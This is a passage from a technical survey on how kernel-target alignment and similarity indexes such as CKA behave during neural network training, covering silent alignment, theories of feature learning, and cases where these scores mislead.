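where G is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, c is the size of the output weights and v is the pattern that the hidden layer produces over the sample. By the time the sharpness begins to fall, v points almost exactly along the labels. The sharpness is roughly proportional to c², so c² shrinks when the sharpness falls. Meanwhile, overshooting makes v longer, through a term proportional to η² that vanishes for infinitesimal steps. The ratio ‖v‖²/c² is therefore higher after the fall than before, and vvᵀ makes up a larger part of K.

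All these scores are uncentred and use the training examples, so they do not by themselves show that larger steps improve alignment on new inputs. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) computed tangent kernels on 128 test images instead. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either 100 training images or eight units per layer. The leading eigenvectors turned quickly at first and the effective rank fell during much of training, but KTA barely changed. Their score was also uncentred, which may have hidden some of the change, because a large constant part, like the one in the MNIST kernel of Jacot and colleagues, limits how much the rest of the kernel can affect KTA. The lack of centring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Baratin and colleagues saw a clear rise in uncentred alignment on held-out images.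 Very small data sets or very narrow networks may also produce less alignment.

### Tangent kernels compared with activations

Baratin, Lou, Jiang, Nikolaou and their respective colleagues all computed their alignment curves from tangent kernels, and Fort and colleagues measured their velocities from tangent kernels too. A rise in one of these alignment curves does not imply that the activations fit the labels better.

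Lou and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on MNIST with every layer frozen except the last. The hidden activations for any given image could not change, but the CKA of the hidden layers' tangent kernels still changed, because the gradients reaching a hidden layer pass through the output weights, which were being trained. A linear readout fitted to any of those hidden layers would have had the same accuracy before and after training.

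In the linear network of Jiang and colleagues, the hidden-layer Gram matrix is vvᵀ, which is almost perfectly aligned with the labels both before and after the sharpness falls. The tangent kernel's alignment rises as the sharpness falls because vvᵀ gains weight relative to c²G. In the single-neuron model of Kunin and colleagues, by contrast, only the hidden layer's alignment rises.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) describe their score in terms of the tangent kernel, but it measures activations because they use only the last layer's tangent kernel, which depends only on the activations of the last hidden layer. They compute this kernel's alignment on training and test inputs at each checkpoint and track the difference, which was large before the late jump in test accuracy known as grokking.

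They also trained a network on partly random labels, a set-up in which test accuracy first rises, then falls and later recovers. Alignment decreased while test accuracy was falling. During the recovery, the training inputs' alignment with their noisy labels overtook the alignment with clean labels on both training and test inputs. Baratin and colleagues had compared noisy labels on training images with clean labels on test images, so both the inputs and the labels differed. Using the same training inputs for both sets of labels isolates the effect of the labels, and shows that the last hidden layer's activations eventually fitted the noisy labels better than the clean ones.

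## Theories of why gradient descent produces alignment, from 2021

Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce the loss, and its update rule has no term for the kernel. The rise in alignment that Baratin and colleagues measured therefore needs an explanation. The available theories simplify heavily, and most cover only linear networks, networks with one hidden layer, or a single step of training.

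### Features that move to speed up learning

Shan and Bordelon started from a model that is not a neural network. It has a table of features Ψ with one column per training input, so its Gram matrix is K = ΨᵀΨ. The predictions f follow gradient descent with this kernel, which means that the errors Δ = f − y obey dΔ/dt = −ηKΔ, where η is the learning rate. Meanwhile the features move in the direction that most reduces the loss after the next step. For small steps, this gives

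dΨ/dt = γηΨΔΔᵀ,

where γ sets how fast the features move. With γ = 0 the kernel is fixed.

The final kernel follows from a conserved quantity. K changes at the rate γη(KΔΔᵀ + ΔΔᵀK), and γΔΔᵀ changes at exactly minus that rate, so K + γΔΔᵀ stays constant. If the predictions start at zero, Δ starts at −y. If training fits the labels, Δ ends at zero. The final kernel is therefore

K₀ + γyyᵀ,

the initial kernel plus a multiple of the target kernel.

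In the earlier example of four inputs in a wide rectangle, the kernel has eigenvalues 16 for the left–right pattern and 4 for the up–down pattern. Training on the up–down target with γ = 3 and η = 1 raises the up–down eigenvalue from 4 to 4 + 3·4 = 16, and KTA rises from 0.24 to 0.71. The error falls to one per cent of its initial value after 0.33 units of time, compared with 1.15 for the fixed kernel. In this model, alignment results from features changing in a way that speeds up learning.

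The formula assumes that the error reaches zero, and it fails when the initial features represent the target poorly. The diagonal target is orthogonal to every feature of the rectangle, so ΨΔ is zero at the start and the predictions and features never change. If the target is an equal mixture of the left–right and diagonal patterns, a fixed kernel leaves half of the squared error. With γ = 3, features that change during training leave a third of it, and KTA rises from 0.49 to 0.79. The kernel does not align fully with the target because this rule cannot increase the number of independent patterns among the features. Nonlinear networks are less restricted because their gradients can acquire patterns that were absent at the start.

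Shan and Bordelon compared the model with real training. In the odd–even MNIST network described earlier, KTA rose substantially and then levelled off. They also trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They divided its output by γ and multiplied the learning rate by γ², which leaves the initial speed of learning about the same but makes the gradients change faster. At γ = 1 the kernel hardly changed. At larger values of γ, alignment rose sooner and ended higher, and the loss dropped faster once alignment had begun.

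Shan and Bordelon then chose the model's γ to match the initial and final alignment in one of these runs. Starting from the network's own initial kernel, the model produced loss and alignment curves similar in shape to the network's. The fit fixes both ends of the alignment curve, so only the loss curve and the path between those ends test the model. They computed all the kernels on training inputs, which they list as a limitation.

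### The parts of the tangent kernel that align

In the model, features are chosen to speed up learning. Real networks have no such step, so the model does not explain how gradient descent on weights would have a similar effect. Shan and Bordelon split the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) into two parts. One is the hidden-layer kernel, which comes from the output weights, and the other comes from the hidden weights.

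The analysis assumes that each neuron stays active for the same inputs throughout training and that the predictions correlate positively with the labels. Under these assumptions, early in training on P inputs, the hidden-layer kernel grows about P/2 times as fast along the labels as along an average direction. The other part grows at the same rate in every direction, so it doesn't contribute to alignment. Simulations agreed with both predictions. They used random points on a sphere with random binary labels, which means that a kernel can align with training labels that contain no pattern.

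A network with several outputs has a tangent kernel for each one, and Shan and Bordelon asked whether each kernel aligns with its own class or all of them align with every class. A score for the combined outputs does not distinguish these cases, so they computed the KTA of each output's kernel with the labels of each class (coded 1 for the class and 0 otherwise) and divided it by the average over outputs. In a network with 500 hidden units trained on the ten MNIST digits, each output's kernel aligned most with its own class, which they called kernel specialisation. A convolutional network trained on only two classes of CIFAR-10 gave the same result.

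All outputs share the hidden-layer kernel, so specialisation in the tangent kernel must come from the gradients with respect to the hidden weights, which depend on each output's own weights. Scores computed from activations therefore cannot detect it. In the theory, a neuron that is active for one class is active for another only about half the time, so an output's kernel grows about twice as fast along its own class as along the others. Measurements on a mixture of ten Gaussian clouds showed roughly this factor of two. In linear networks every neuron is always active, and a four-layer linear network with ten outputs did not specialise.

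### Silent alignment

In networks with small initial weights, the kernel can align while the loss is still almost flat. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this silent alignment and derived it for a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = a·(Wx). The labels are y = sβ·x, where β is a vector of length one and s is the strength of the signal. The inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, here 1. With a learning rate of 1, the weights obey

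da/dt = W(sβ − Wᵀa), dW/dt = a(sβ − Wᵀa)ᵀ.

The vector Wᵀa is the linear map that the network currently computes. If the initial weights have a small scale σ, this product of two small quantities is of order σ² and can be dropped at first. Write p = Wβ for the hidden layer's response to the target direction. The equations become

dp/dt = sa, da/dt = sp.

The sum a + p grows as e^(st) and the difference a − p shrinks as e^(−st), so p and a become nearly equal over a time of about 1/s. For any direction v perpendicular to β, Wv does not change. The hidden layer therefore soon responds much more strongly to the target direction than to directions perpendicular to it.

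If the hidden layer is as wide as the input and both are large, the squared length of Wβ grows by a factor of about cosh(2st), which is 3.8 at t = 1/s and 27 at t = 2/s. With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the network's output at t = 2 is still only 0.3 per cent of the target, so the loss has barely changed.

The output grows as e^(2st) from a size of order σ², so the loss falls at about t = (1/(2s))log(s/σ²). In the example, the output reaches half the target's size at about t = 5. Reducing σ to 0.001 delays this to about t = 7.3, but the alignment still forms in a time of about 1/s. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the gap between the alignment forming and the loss falling.

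By the time the loss falls, W is close to aβᵀ. After that, only the length of a changes, following an S-shaped curve, so both kernels grow without changing shape. Because almost all of the fitting takes place with a kernel that already has its final shape, the finished network's predictions agree with kernel regression using the final tangent kernel, up to an error that goes to zero as σ does.

Atanasov and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. Alignment settled by about step 50, before the loss and the kernel's size began to change at about step 300. On test images, regression with the final tangent kernel reproduced the network's predictions well, unlike regression with the initial kernel. A Wide ResNet trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly.

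Alignment and the fall in loss are less reliably separated in other settings. With three or more layers of weights, the times at which they occur grow as the same power of 1/σ, so smaller initial weights do not increase the ratio between them, although alignment still came first in the experiments. With several outputs, the target has components of different strengths, and the two stages are separate only if the weakest component aligns before the strongest is learned. If the strongest is ten times as strong as the weakest, log(s/σ²) for the strongest must be well above 10, so σ² must be far below s/22,000.

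### Why unwhitened data weaken the effect

If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the early equation for the hidden weights becomes dW/dt = saβᵀΣ. The hidden layer then responds to the direction Σβ instead of β, which gives too much weight to high-variance directions. The network must respond to β to fit the labels, so the hidden weights have to change direction again while the loss is falling. This changes the kernel's shape during fitting, so the condition for silent alignment no longer holds.

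For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1, and the target is x₁ + 2x₂, so both inputs contribute equally to it. During the plateau, the hidden layer comes to compute a multiple of 2x₁ + x₂. The KTA of the hidden-layer kernel is the squared correlation between this function and the target, which is 0.74. The KTA reaches 1 only as the loss falls.

Atanasov and colleagues varied the amount of whitening for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Alignment quickly reached its final level when the images were whitened. With less whitening, it took longer and kept changing while the loss was decreasing. Regression with the final tangent kernel also matched the trained network less closely, though still much better than regression with the initial kernel did. Ordinary images are not whitened, so they should not be expected to show the clean separation at steps 50 and 300.

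### Two kernels with different final scores

After training, the linear network has W = aβᵀ, so its hidden-layer kernel is proportional to the target kernel (β·x)(β·x′) and has a KTA of 1.

The tangent kernel has an additional term. The gradient of the output with respect to W contributes ‖a‖²x·x′, which treats all directions alike, and the total is proportional to

xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′.

If the whitened training inputs span d directions, the Gram matrix has d nonzero eigenvalues. In suitable units the one along the labels is 2 and the other d − 1 are 1, so

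KTA = 2/√(2² + d − 1) = 2/√(d + 3).

For d = 97 this is 0.2. When the layers are wide, the tangent kernel's eigenvalues start out about equal, so its initial score is 1/√97, or about 0.1. Training therefore aligns the hidden-layer kernel fully with the target kernel but only doubles the tangent kernel's score. The final score of 0.2 is the highest possible in this network, although it looks like weak alignment. In the single-neuron model of Kunin and colleagues, the tangent kernel failed to align because the outgoing weight was much larger than the incoming ones. Here the tangent score is low even though the two layers have equal size.

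More layers raise the score of the tangent kernel. With L layers of weights, each hidden layer contributes another copy of ββᵀ, so the eigenvalue along the labels becomes L and KTA becomes L/√(L² + d − 1). For d = 97 the final scores are:

| Layers of weights | Hidden-layer kernels | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 |

Shan and Bordelon derived the same dependence on depth, and noted that the number of hidden layers plays the role of γ in K₀ + γyyᵀ. They then trained ReLU networks of different depths on MNIST. The networks began with similar tangent alignment, and the deeper ones ended with more. This matches the prediction, but in the linear theory the increase in tangent alignment with depth does not reflect the quality of the activations, because every hidden layer scores 1 at every depth.

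### Alignment during a loss plateau

Whitened data and linear networks are a narrow basis for a general account. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* looked for silent alignment in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. It divided each network's output by a constant γ, which ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, and used fresh examples at every training step. If multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, dividing the output by γ has the same effect as dividing every initial weight by γ^(1/L), so a large γ acts like small initial weights.

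At large γ the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. During the plateau, the last hidden layer's kernel became more aligned with the labels. A model with a single weight w, repeated L times so that the output is w^L/γ, explains the length of the plateau. The weight has to grow until w^L is about γ, which takes a time proportional to γ/η when L is 3 or more. With time in units of γ/η, the early loss curves for different large γ coincided. The alignment curves also agreed closely, with slightly higher scores at larger γ.

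These measurements extend silent alignment beyond whitened data, although the alignment can dip rather than rise if the divisor is the kernel's Frobenius or operator norm instead of its trace. For example, suppose a kernel starts with eleven eigenvalues equal to 1, one of them along the target. Later, the target's eigenvalue is 1.2, one unrelated direction has eigenvalue 5, and the rest are zero. The alignment has then risen if the divisor is the trace, but fallen if it is either norm.

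| Divisor | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Operator norm | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The target's share of the total variance has doubled, which raises the trace version. But the remaining variance has gathered in one unrelated direction, which lowers alignment under the other two norms. Whether the kernel has moved towards the target depends on whether one cares more about the target's share or about how the remaining variance is spread. The trace version also has an artefact. In a convolutional network, it fell after the loss had dropped, because many small eigenvalues grew and the trace increased faster than the numerator.

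As the loss dropped at the end of the plateau, sharpness rose to about 2/η, the edge of stability. The mechanism of Jiang and colleagues, in which alignment increases as sharpness falls, can operate only after that point. Small initial weights and large learning rates can therefore both raise alignment in the same run, at different times.

Studies disagree about whether silent alignment occurs with the Adam optimiser. The feature-learning-strength study argues that it does not, because Adam rescales small gradients and so leaves the plateau at once. Yet Atanasov and colleagues had trained their Wide ResNet with Adam, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and saw alignment stabilise before the kernel grew. The argument against silent alignment is based on the single-weight model, with updates that use only the sign of the gradient. That model can predict the length of a plateau, but its kernel has only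 one direction and cannot turn, so the model cannot settle whether alignment happens before the kernel grows.

### A Bayesian account of hidden-layer kernels

Another approach is to calculate which kernels are most probable given the training labels, without following the path of training. In *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024) did this for nonlinear networks of any depth. They placed a prior distribution on the weights and conditioned on the training labels, which is equivalent to training with Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent.

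In a network of finite width N, random weights produce slightly different hidden-layer kernels each time, with a variance of order 1/N. The labels make some of these kernels more probable than others. The most probable kernel balances how well a Gaussian process with that kernel accounts for the P labels, a term of order P, against how typical the kernel is of random weights, a term of order N. The kernels adapt to the labels when P and N grow together, but not when N goes to infinity with P fixed, because the second term then dominates.

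At the output, the adaptation is driven by

½(C + κI)⁻¹(yyᵀ − C − κI)(C + κI)⁻¹,

where C is the output kernel and κ is the variance of the assumed label noise. The middle factor is the mismatch between the target kernel and the network's own. If the target lies along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, the expression is positive in that direction as long as λ is below ‖y‖² − κ, and negative in every other direction. It therefore pushes the eigenvalue along the labels up and the others down, and both changes raise KTA. The same signal passes backwards through the network to the hidden-layer kernels, weakening exponentially from layer to layer, so layers far from the output receive less of it.

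Fischer and colleagues connect the strength of this adaptation with criticality, the boundary between two qualitatively different regimes that a deep network can be in, depending on the variance of its random weights. Near this boundary, the network's kernels vary most from one draw of the weights to another. The labels then select from a wider range of kernels, so alignment should be stronger. Alignment would then depend on the initial settings as well as on the task. The theory does not describe how alignment develops over time, so it does not predict whether alignment comes before the loss falls.

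### A single gradient step

Two analyses from 2026 give explicit formulas for the earliest stage of feature learning. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) studied one large gradient step on the hidden weights of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target depends only on their component along one direction, w*. After the step, the hidden-layer kernel is approximately the initial kernel applied to stretched inputs, with the component along w* multiplied by √(A + B) and all other components by √A, where A is close to 1 and B grows as η²/d.

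For ReLU neurons, the eigenvalue of the linear function w*·x rises from λ to Aλ + B/(4d), while the eigenvalues of linear functions in perpendicular directions are only multiplied by A. The initial λ is about 1/(4d), so with A = 1 and B = 3 the eigenvalue for the target direction becomes four times as large as the others. In 300 dimensions, this raises the centred alignment with w*·x from about 0.06 to about 0.23. Without centring, the alignment would rise only from 0.005 to 0.02, because the largest eigenvalue, which belongs to a nearly constant function, dominates the norm.

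The kernel's top eigenfunction initially depends only on the input's length. Lobo and colleagues found that after one gradient step it also has a term proportional to the square of the input's component along w*, so the kernel starts to adapt to nonlinear functions of the target direction too. This effect comes from the nonlinearity and cannot occur in a linear network.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, gave up the nonlinearity in order to treat any depth. In their very wide linear networks, the hidden-layer kernel of every layer starts as the input kernel K, the table of inner products of the inputs divided by their dimension. After one step on n examples, the kernel of layer ℓ is

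K + (η²/n²) · [ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6] · KyyᵀK.

The factor in square brackets is 1 for the first hidden layer and 385 for the tenth. With 100 examples labelled ±1, K equal to the identity matrix and η = 1, every layer has a KTA of 0.10 before the step. After the step, the KTA is still 0.10 in the first hidden layer but 0.44 in the tenth. Lou and colleagues had found that alignment peaks before the output, but they measured tangent kernels.

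The added term never lowers KTA on the training inputs, but it changes predictions very little. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that with this term, kernel ridge regression on the same examples gives the old predictor multiplied by a constant of at least 1, and exactly 1 without a ridge penalty. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change a prediction's sign, so a classifier that uses the sign would assign every input the same class as before, however much the alignment had risen. In a related earlier result, Atanasov and colleagues found that for linear networks on whitened data, fitting the training labels exactly with the tangent kernel from any point in training gives the same function.

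For regression the constant does matter, because a ridge penalty shrinks predictions and the constant partly undoes this. This reduces bias but amplifies label noise. When the inputs have equal variance in all directions, Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that no choice of penalty and step size makes the updated kernel better than the original with its best penalty. The same holds if one direction has extra variance but is unrelated to the target.

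An advantage appears when the high-variance direction is relevant to the target and the noise is moderate. Suppose, for example, that there is one training example for every five input dimensions and that one direction has 11 times the variance of the others. Their formula then guarantees an improvement if the squared cosine between this direction and the target direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the variance of the label noise.

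## How the score can change while the readable information does not, from 2021

The single gradient step that Bhandarkar and Hanin analysed can raise alignment without changing a classifier's decisions. One unusual input can also reduce alignment almost to zero without any loss of accuracy.

Suppose a layer has one neuron whose activation equals the label, +1 for half of m inputs and −1 for the other half. Its CKA with the labels is 1. Now add a second neuron whose activation is c for one input and zero for all the others. A readout that ignores the second neuron is as accurate as before, but the score becomes

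CKA = (m² + c²) / (m√(m² + 2c² + c⁴(1 − 1/m)²)).

For 1,000 inputs, this gives:

| Activation c for the one input | CKA with the labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.995 |
| 32 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |

As c grows, the score tends to 1/(m − 1), which is about 0.001 here.

The earlier two-kernel counterexample, yyᵀ + 10zzᵀ, also scored 0.10 despite an exact readout, but that representation was hard to learn from with few labels. A learner with one labelled input per class had an expected error of 25 per cent. With the outlier at c = 100, the same learner makes no errors unless it draws the outlier. This happens once in 500 draws and makes it misclassify about half of the inputs, so its expected error is only 0.1 per cent. Two representations with the same score can therefore differ by a factor of 250 in the expected error of a learner with few labels. The outlier does limit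 gradient descent with finite steps, because it raises the largest eigenvalue from about 1,000 to about 10,000 and so reduces the largest stable learning rate to about a tenth of what it was.

### Moving part of the data

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this effect. Start from a centred representation, leave a share q of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the modified representation tends to

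[q/(1 − q)] · [‖μ‖²/E‖x‖²] · √D.

Here μ is the mean activation vector of the inputs that stayed, and E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of all the original activation vectors. D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio, another measure of effective rank. If the original representation is the balanced labels and only one input stays, q is 1/m and the other factors are 1, which gives 1/(m − 1) again. (After centring, moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way.)

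The formula does not depend on the direction of the move. Once the moved inputs are very far away, the centred Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which inputs moved. CKA then measures how well the original representation aligns with the split into moved and unmoved inputs, whatever else the two representations share. The move does not affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move.

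Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted an SVM to the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output, and it classified about 91 per cent of them correctly. Then they moved some of these activations in a direction that did not cross the SVM's boundaries. CKA between the original and modified activations quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate on both. Moving the activations of just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they were moved much further.

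Using a Gaussian kernel does not reliably prevent these changes in score. In a test with points from two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions, moving one cube away from the other lowered CKA below 0.2 with both a linear kernel and Gaussian kernels of ordinary width. The score was stable with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, but such a kernel responds only to very close pairs of points, and Davari and colleagues consider it much less informative. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes a different index, based on maps between functions defined on the two representations. Under similar changes that preserved linear separability, this index dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78, while CKA kept falling.

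### Networks trained to produce a chosen similarity map

Researchers often plot CKA between every pair of layers in a network as a square map. Davari and colleagues asked whether they could change such a map without changing what the network does. They continued training the CIFAR-10 network with two objectives, one that kept its outputs close to the original ones and one that pushed its CKA map towards one they had chosen.

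The original network was 85.9 per cent accurate. After training to maximise the similarity of all layers, it was 85.5 per cent accurate, and after training to minimise it, 85.4 per cent. Networks trained to show a picture in the map of similarity between layers, such as a Christmas tree or a sword, were at least 85.3 per cent accurate. Training also gave wide ResNet-34 networks almost the same map as a narrow one, although earlier work had attributed the difference between their maps to width. Accuracy changed by about half a percentage point at most.

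They had not specified how the network should change its activations. They plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar and found that part of a single class had moved far from everything else, as in their theorem.

These networks were trained to produce misleading maps, so they are not evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effect. Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They are most concerned about comparisons in which the training procedure is unknown or differs between models, as with downloaded pretrained networks.

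### A few dominant inputs

Outliers arise in ordinary training. The CKA maps of very deep or very wide networks often contain a large block of consecutive layers that are highly similar to each other. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a few images.

Linear CKA can be written in terms of the principal components of two layers:

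CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ(uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σλ′ⱼ²),

where λᵢ is the variance along a component of one layer and uᵢ is the corresponding pattern over the inputs, scaled to length one. Primes mark the other layer. If the first component carries almost all the variance in both layers, CKA is close to (u₁·u′₁)² and depends on hardly anything else. This was the situation inside the blocks. Most images had small values along the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median, and these were the same images throughout a block.

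The dominant images in each network looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet with 164 layers and white ones in a network with the same architecture but a different random seed. Replacing a dominant image with a solid patch of its background colour produced even larger activations. When Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10 per cent of images out of the CKA calculation, without changing the networks, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. Weaker blocks also appeared with Gaussian kernels and with kernels that ignore the length of the activation vectors.

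To test whether the blocks were needed for accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component accounted for more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks without lowering accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose slightly. They caution that the penalty may have affected accuracy in other ways. Their networks were large relative to the training sets, and small networks trained on CIFAR-10 had no blocks.

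The block pattern was partly visible after the first epoch and changed little after epoch 20, but the dominant images responsible for it kept changing until much later. The CKA between each checkpoint and the final one could therefore rise or fall during training because a different handful of images had become dominant.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can have high CKA because of similarities among the inputs, rather than anything the networks learned. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, so the Gram matrices of both networks resemble the Gram matrix of the raw inputs and therefore each other.

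Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They made two random networks by adding large independent noise to all its weights. In the first layer, CKA between the random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues found a related effect in the early layers of three networks, one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels and one left untrained. These layers had high CKA with each other, although their filters looked very different and linear readouts from them differed in accuracy.

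The correction that Cui and colleagues propose treats the similarity of the inputs as a confounder. If K is a layer's Gram matrix and K⁰ that of the raw inputs, they subtract from K the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best by least squares:

K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K, K⁰⟩_F / ‖K⁰‖_F².

The difference can have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so they set the negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale the result before computing CKA. In the ResNet example, the corrected score was, as expected, higher for the original and its fine-tuned copy (0.72) than for the random pair (0.43).

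They also compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. These pairs should be more alike than random pairs in the early layers, where both kinds of network learn simple visual features. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected this similarity in either none or 28 per cent of the 50 pairs, depending on how the random networks were made. The corrected score detected it in all 50. From the fifth block onwards, neither score detected it in more than 4 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that high-level features differ between the two data sets. They also suggest that a linear correction may not suit deep layers, whose similarities depend on the inputs in more complicated ways.

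### Testing indexes against changes in function

All these examples rest on a judgement about which changes matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) instead measured whether an index responds, as it should, to changes that affect what a network can do and ignores changes that do not. They compared CKA with PWCCA, the weighted form of CCA, and with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the sum of the squared distances that remain after rotating one set of activation vectors as close as possible to the other.

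One experiment used the last layer of BERT base, a language model with 768 neurons per layer. Ding and colleagues deleted the layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and fitted a linear readout to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a change as detected when it exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different random seeds.

| Index | Components deleted before detection | Readout accuracy at that point |
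|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Before any deletion, the readout's accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It had lost more than half of that advantage by the time CKA detected a change.

The spectrum explains this delay. If only the k largest components remain, CKA with the original layer is √(Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²), where λᵢ is the variance of the i-th largest component. If there are 768 components and λᵢ is proportional to 1/i, keeping only the ten largest leaves 41 per cent of the total variance, but CKA is still 0.97 because squaring the variances gives the small ones very little weight.

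PWCCA had the opposite weakness. For two BERT models trained from different seeds, PWCCA gave their seventh layers a lower similarity score than it gave the seventh layer of one model and any other layer of that same model.

Their benchmark extends the idea to large collections of representations. They took the most accurate representation in a collection as the reference, and measured every other one's distance from it and difference in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between the two:

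| What varies | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Matching questions with answers | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer of BERT | Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
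| Both training seeds | Pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer of a ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| Seed of a ResNet | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

CKA did best when the layer varied and worst when components were deleted. Procrustes was the most consistent, but its average over the language tests was only slightly higher than CKA's (0.58 against 0.56), and the two were about equal on images. No index predicted much about accuracy on unusual inputs when the networks differed in all their training seeds. Correcting for input similarity did not change this. In a comparable test with 50 ResNets and corrupted images, Cui and colleagues found that the correction raised the average correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

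Klabunde and colleagues report that in studies of the link between representations and behaviour, no measure was consistently better than the others. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another and measures how well the combined network works. It finds CKA harder to interpret than stitching because CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

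### The average over targets and a single target

CKA gives little weight to small components because it is an average over targets, as Harvey and colleagues showed. They also give the inner product of the two layers' best readouts for one fixed target z. With K_X and K_Y as the layers' centred Gram matrices, it is proportional to

zᵀK_X K_Y z.

For a target y of length one, yᵀK_X K_Y y ranges from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). CKA normalises the average of this quantity over random targets, which can hide wide variation between targets.

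For example, suppose two layers have one neuron each, with centred activations scaled to length one and a correlation of 0.87. Their CKA is the square of the correlation, 0.75. The inner product of the readouts' predictions can be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.81, depending on the target. It is lowest when the target has a correlation of −0.26 with one neuron and 0.26 with the other. One readout then has a negative weight and the other a positive one, so their predictions have a correlation of −0.87. The layers give nearly opposite predictions for this target, but each explains only 7 per cent of its variance.

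The average also treats every pattern of values over the inputs as an equally likely target, including patterns that no one would want to predict. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a comparison could use a fixed set of relevant targets instead. If those targets have the second-moment matrix K_z = E[zzᵀ], the average in their formula becomes tr(K_X K_z K_Y).

Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues proved that a small Procrustes distance between two layers implies a small average difference between their readouts, after suitable normalisation. The converse is guaranteed only when the difference between the layers' Gram matrices has a low participation ratio.

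Even if two representations agreed on every readout, their internal organisation could still differ. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of similarity measures in neuroscience. It cites experiments by Avitan and Golan in which the model with the best linear readout was often not the one that had generated the data.

### Copies of the same feature

CKA can be low even when two networks use exactly the same features, though one might expect any reasonable index to rate such networks as highly similar. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study networks that solve a hard task without superfluous neurons. They prove that if a linear map (plus a constant) relates the activations of two such networks at two adjacent layers, then the individual neurons that the task uses also match, apart from order and scale.

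A 2021 counterexample concerns representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of pairwise similarities. If a neuron in one network is replaced with M copies, and its original outgoing weights are divided equally among them, the network still computes the same function from the same features. But that neuron's contribution to the Gram matrix becomes M times as large. As M grows, the RSA score approaches a value below 1.

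Copies lower linear CKA too. If the original layer has N uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, CKA between it and the layer with the copies is

(M + N − 1) / √(N(M² + N − 1)),

which tends to 1/√N. With 100 neurons it is 0.77 for ten copies and 0.20 for 100 copies, and its limit is 0.1.

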